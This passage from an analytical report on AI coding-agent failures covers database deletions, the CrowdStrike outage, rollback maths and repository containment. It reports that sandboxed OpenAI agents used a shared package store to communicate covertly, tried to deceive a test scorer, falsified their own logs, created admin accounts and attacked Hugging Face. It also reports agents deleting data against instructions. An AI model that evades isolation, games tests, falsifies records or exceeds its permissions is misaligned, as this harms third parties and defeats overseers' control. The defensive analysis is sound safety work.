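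Recovery is not always complete. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset all 22 tables of a personal project's live database after mistaking it for a temporary one. The agent reported its mistake within minutes, but backups and other sources supplied most, not all, of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*).

These cases are encouraging about single accidents, but less so about correlated ones. Grigorev and PocketOS both needed help from their hosting companies, and Amazon's staff spent most of an hour on a call about one database before passing the problem to colleagues. If one bad instruction led agents at a thousand companies to delete their databases on the same day, they would all need that help at once.

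### How delay multiplies the harm

The harm before repair depends on how long people take to find a fault, how long they take to roll it back and how fast it spreads in the meantime. Suppose E₀ programs have the fault at the start and the number doubles every T hours. If people detect it after D hours and need another B hours to roll it back, the number of exposed programs by then is

$$E = E_0 \cdot 2^{(D+B)/T}$$

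Suppose also that each exposed program causes an average harm of h per hour, for example because an attacker might break into it. Adding this up over the whole period gives the total harm before repair:

$$H = h\,E_0\,\frac{T}{\ln 2}\left(2^{(D+B)/T}-1\right)$$

Suppose a fault starts in one program, the number of affected programs doubles every six hours, and rollback is instant once the fault is detected. The fault reaches 16 programs if detection takes one day and 4,096 if it takes three. Total exposure rises from about 130 program-hours to about 35,400, so tripling the detection time makes the harm 273 times as large. If attackers have a one-in-10,000 chance per hour of breaking into each exposed program, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.013 to 3.5.

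Rollback time matters as much as detection time. If approval of the revert takes six hours, the number of exposed programs doubles again. Slowing the spread helps just as much. If the number doubles every 12 hours instead of every six, 64 programs are exposed after three days instead of 4,096.

Such growth can't last long. If only 500 of the company's programs connect to servers, the fault reaches all of them after about nine doublings, or a little over two days. From then on, the harm grows only in proportion to time. The six-hour doubling time is an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast an ordinary shortcut spreads among agents. If the doubling time were two weeks, a three-day delay would add only about 16% to the number of exposed programs.

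If a shared trigger gives N programs the fault almost at once, the harm is roughly hN(D + B), with no doubling, plus any damage done on first contact. Early detection can't prevent that first damage unless the fault reaches some programs before others.

People often notice an agent's mistakes late. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 public incidents with coding agents. None of the reports described anyone noticing a problem before the agent acted, and in 16 incidents people noticed only after the damage. Yan chose well-documented cases of lost control, so these numbers don't measure how often people catch mistakes in time.

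### The CrowdStrike update

The best-documented example of a fast rollback and a slow recovery involved no AI agents. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small data file for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on customers' computers. The file described suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect. It required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it (CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024).

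*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) estimates that the faulty update affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so it affected an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that came online later. It didn't repair those that had already crashed, because many could not stay on long enough to download the corrected version. Restarting was sometimes enough. Otherwise someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines might also need a recovery key. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers.

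CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repairs to 22 July. On 24 July, more than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online, and by 29 July about 99% were, within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair was probably higher. Recovery took more than ten days, roughly 200 times as long as withdrawing the faulty update.

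The outage would have passed the $1 billion threshold if the average affected machine had cost its owner about $118. A few hours of lost work and a technician's visit could easily cost more than that. So a shared trigger can probably cause a catastrophe, in the sense used here, without any copying, even if the company responsible withdraws it within an hour and a half.

Compared with this, a bad instruction file would be easier to withdraw, because agents don't crash when they load it and will read the corrected version in their next session. But it would be harder to notice. People notice at once when millions of computers crash, while a program with its certificate checks turned off may seem to work perfectly for months.

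CrowdStrike's release of the file is a closer parallel. The company released new software versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was data, not code, and it went to all customers without those stages. Four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble, and a bug in an automatic checker let this one through. Another company could easily make the same mistake by releasing its code in stages but not its instruction files.

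### Staged release, protected branches and backups

Besides reverts, good engineering teams use staged release, which limits how many systems receive a fault before anyone notices it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a process in which new files now go to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. After each step, the company waits, measures the effects, and rolls the file back if there are problems. If the faulty July 2024 update had gone first to 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had found the fault before going further, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

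Staged release works if the fault shows up in the measurements. Crashes do, but switching off certificate checks would probably make the figures look better, because fewer connections would fail. Waiting longer after each step doesn't help much if nobody is measuring the right thing. Staged release is also harder for instruction files, since every agent session that starts from the updated main code gets the new text. A company would have to build a way to give it to a few agents first.

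Protected branches preserve the history that reverts depend on. A team can set its Git server to refuse any command that deletes a branch or overwrites its history, whichever agent sends it. Restrictions inside the agent's own software are less reliable. Yan describes a developer who loaded 14 rules into Google's Gemini CLI to block branch deletion and other dangerous commands. The agent still deleted a branch twice, and the developer restored it from the server's copy. Written instructions are even less reliable. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026).

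But a protected branch holds only what somebody has sent to the server, not unsaved work on a developer's machine. An agent may also be able to switch the protection off, as agents at Manji's company did with the approval rule.

Separate backups are the main protection for data. They have to be kept where the agent can't delete them, and the automatic backups in Grigorev's case weren't. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control and restores one every day to check that it works. Backups also have to go back further than the time it takes to notice a problem. In one of Yan's cases, a corrupted file had reached both version control and the backups before anyone saw it. If a company keeps daily copies for a week and finds the damage after ten days, every copy may contain it.

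Another option is to save the earlier state automatically before each dangerous action. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that does this for file changes and database writes, but the system can't take back sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue of 536 tools that agents can use suggests that such actions are common. It places 203 tools outside the safest class, including 115 in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. These are cautious draft ratings made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the catalogue for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the others moved to a class for actions that are harder to undo.

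| Harm | Does a revert undo it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Bad line in an instruction file | Yes, for sessions that start from the corrected code | Staged release |
| Faulty program on servers or customers' machines | Only once they install the corrected version | Staged release |
| Deleted branch | No, but another copy of the repository can restore it | Protected branches |
| Deleted production data | No | Separate backups, a delay before deletion |
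| Leaked password or key | No | Replacing it |
| Code that copied a bad pattern | Only in the copies somebody finds | Automatic checks of all the code |
| Private data that outsiders have seen | No | Nothing can make it private again |

Together, these measures cover most accidents that people notice quickly, including large ones. They are weakest against a fault that spreads unnoticed and lets attackers steal something, because detection takes a long time and nobody can reverse the theft. Tests for the specific fault would help most there. At the invented company, a nightly check that every program rejects a false certificate could cut detection time from months to a day.

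## Whether repository boundaries keep damage local

Even if nobody catches a harmful change in time to reject it or roll it back, its effects may stay within one repository. Most coding agents work in one repository at a time, and many can't change anything outside it.

### The case for containment

Agents often run in sandboxes that limit the files, programs and networks they can reach, and permissions limit what their accounts may change. An agent working on an online shop, for example, may be able to edit only the shop's code. If it leaves a bad line in the shop's instruction file, agents at other companies will never load it. Other companies also use different models, tests and settings, so text that misleads the shop's agents might have no effect on theirs.

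Repository boundaries can stop a bad habit even if it spreads freely inside each repository. Suppose a habit that enters a repository eventually reaches s agents there, and each carries it into an average of q other repositories. Each affected repository then leads to an average of s × q more. As an illustration, if s is 40 and q is 0.01, that average is 0.4, and the habit reaches fewer than two repositories on average, including the first. If q is 0.05, each affected repository leads to two more, and the habit can keep spreading. Epidemiologists make a similar calculation for infections that pass easily within households but rarely between them.

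Containment therefore depends on keeping q very small, and several ordinary parts of software development raise it.

### What crosses the boundaries

Many companies run an internal package store, which keeps copies of packages for their own machines. The store can improve isolation because agents can install software without connecting directly to the internet. But agents from many repositories then depend on one system, and if they can write to it, they can affect one another.

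Damage can spread beyond one repository when credentials give more access than the task needs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a key to the company's whole hosting account, and the Shai-Hulud worms used stolen publishing keys to spread between projects.

Build systems run code from many repositories, sometimes before anyone has approved it, so damage can spread from one repository to others. Shared configuration can also spread damage, for example if a company gives all its repositories the same instruction file.

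The security company Rapid7 counts package stores, build systems and sandbox software as part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why.

### How isolated agents found one another

That month, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

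OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. Starting on 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents installed software from the same internal package store, which ran on a product called Artifactory.

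ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the package store and left a message there asking for ideas. This required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved.

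The early growth soon slowed, and only 76 agents had posted after six hours. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, so the number of stuck agents searching the store may have limited growth more than any reluctance to take part.

The agents also kept work going after individual runs ended. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

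### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

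On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced it. Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, the share taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total.

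Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping others. The labels, which the investigators did not check closely, suggest that most agents had their own reasons to join and that the board gave them a common target.

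Agents also followed each other's example. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this agent went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Recklessness explains only part of this behaviour. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they also wanted to deceive people. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Of the 100 in the sample, 66 were also interested in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. An agent that pursued only its own task would have had less reason to run those experiments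 or seek that access.

#### Copied habits

The message board let Wijk and colleagues see some habits pass from one agent to another. Two agents separately thought of creating a personal inbox on the board, about five hours apart. Later, another agent looked at an existing inbox, noted that this was a new convention, and made one for itself without being asked. The researchers could tell invention from copying because they could see what each agent had read.

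Agents also spread a more harmful habit in the same way: falsifying the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. At least three agents seem to have done this before the first popular method appeared, but their methods did not spread. The popular one came with code and instructions that other agents could use immediately. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests.

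This is better evidence of spread than the number of agents that joined the attack, because agents with impossible tasks might have looked for similar shortcuts on their own. It also suggests that a bad habit spreads more easily if an agent turns it into reusable code, as coding agents often do with their work.

### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to take part. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and avoided it. OpenAI describes others that "walked away" after calling the attack unethical, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents sometimes restrained one another. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

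These refusals did little to contain the attack, because the agents that refused did not tell anybody outside the board. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Each refusal only slightly lowers the share of readers that adopt a behaviour. A report to someone who could stop the test might have ended the attack, so a simple reporting channel could help far more than a few extra refusals.

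### What ended the activity

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs but could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It then stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

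OpenAI had received earlier warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another such board, but the on-call responders told them they didn't need to stop the test. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. Agents had a new board running by 8 July.

Deleting the messages did not stop the behavior, probably because the model had learned it. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this. Rolling back a shared store doesn't change the model's weights, so new agents will have the same tendency.

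On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Here the useful material was in the store rather than the weights, and it passed between models without any conversation. This is closer to how a later coding agent might use something harmful it finds in a repository.

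### Damage beyond OpenAI

OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but the rest were enough to gain access.

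The reported harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, partly because the 700 agents were mostly attacking the same company.

The incident also shows that a behaviour can damage organisations whose own agents have not adopted it. There is no sign that other companies' agents took up the attack, so differences between organisations may have helped to contain the behaviour. But those differences did not protect Hugging Face, which was harmed even though it ran none of the agents involved.

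Two other events show how shared systems could have spread the damage. In one, an agent opened a draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, and the build system automatically ran the agent's code even though nobody had merged it. In the other, agents replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's package store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine loaded it. If many machines had loaded it, that one altered file could have affected them all, as a bad public package can.

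### How far the case applies to ordinary repositories

The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can join the same harmful project within hours, and that separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can all write to one store. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an ordinary codebase.

The messages account for much of the difference. Agents on the board deliberately asked for help, shared tools and gave orders, and their messages took effect at once, without review or testing. A misleading line in an instruction file or an insecure function usually involves no such exchange, and someone may have to approve it before other agents see it.

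The tasks were also unusual because they required agents to break into software, and many could not be done in the permitted way. The research model's training had encouraged persistence and collaboration, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. JFrog (2026), the company that makes Artifactory, reports that the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single chip. Few companies would let agents use nearly that much computing time on tasks they can't finish.

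OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If an ordinary bad habit fell as much, even an R of 50 would drop below 1. But an agent that finds hundreds of others already at work may be harder to restrain than one in a test designed after the event.

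The 90% figure covers only agents that were already active on the board and, as Anderson acknowledges, probably looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. Many of the others may never have found the board, so these lower figures don't measure willingness to join the attack either.

In July, before the investigation, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there was no rogue agent, since ExploitGym systems are built to hack into servers. He said the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. The impossible tasks and the shared package store support his criticism of OpenAI. But the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope.

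#### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They also could not run the main research model themselves.

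The three researchers estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many records were missing. The records were too long for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and was one of the models involved in the attack. The message count comes from the store's own records and is fairly reliable, but the estimate of 700 attackers and the findings about motives depend more on how the model interpreted the records.

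### Which boundaries have to be independent

OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes, no direct internet access and no approved way to talk to one another, but the package store provided a way around all three barriers. Three independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in 1 case out of 1,000, whereas three barriers that all depend on one system with a 10% failure rate will fail together in 100 cases out of 1,000.

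Containment holds only if a failure in the shared store does not also give agents internet access, credentials for other systems or control over the monitors. OpenAI likewise calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" in its technical report. Since the incident, the company has restricted network access at both the sandbox and the wider cluster of machines, with measures to stop agents or compromised services from changing those restrictions. It has also removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran.

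Monitoring needs the same independence. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors after learning about the incident. The falsified records are a reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

Changes to the store can lower R directly. Suppose 1,000 agents read a shared store, 20% of them adopt a bad habit from it, and each adopter has a 1% chance of leaving a new copy. Nobody reviews the store, so m is 1, and R is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2.

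If agents can only read from the store, they can't leave a copy there, so R through the store is zero. They could still spread the habit through other channels. The restriction has to cover temporary copies as well as the main packages, because many stores save a copy of whatever a user requests, and an agent could otherwise change what others see just by requesting something. A read-only store also doesn't protect agents from a bad package that somebody else has put there, since that is a shared trigger.

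Giving each group of agents its own cache of temporary copies reduces the number of agents that read each cache. If the company divides the 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50, R falls from 2 to 0.1. The groups have to match the tasks that agents share. If all 1,000 agents work on one project and need a common cache, separating projects won't help them. Separate caches also won't help if they all collect the same bad package from outside.

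Narrow credentials lower q, the average number of other repositories to which each affected agent spreads the habit. Suppose 40 agents in a repository have the habit, and each has credentials for 20 other repositories, with a 1% chance of planting the habit in each one. Then q is 0.2, and one affected repository leads to an average of eight more. If each agent has credentials for only one other repository, q is 0.01 and the average falls to 0.4, so the habit dies out. An agent with credentials for only its own repository can't spread the habit this way.

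But narrow credentials help only if systems require them. OpenAI removed the agents' shared login for the package store on 5 and 6 July, yet by 8 July the agents were writing to the rebuilt store without logging in. Old keys also have to stop working after an incident, or a later agent can use them, as happened on 19 July.
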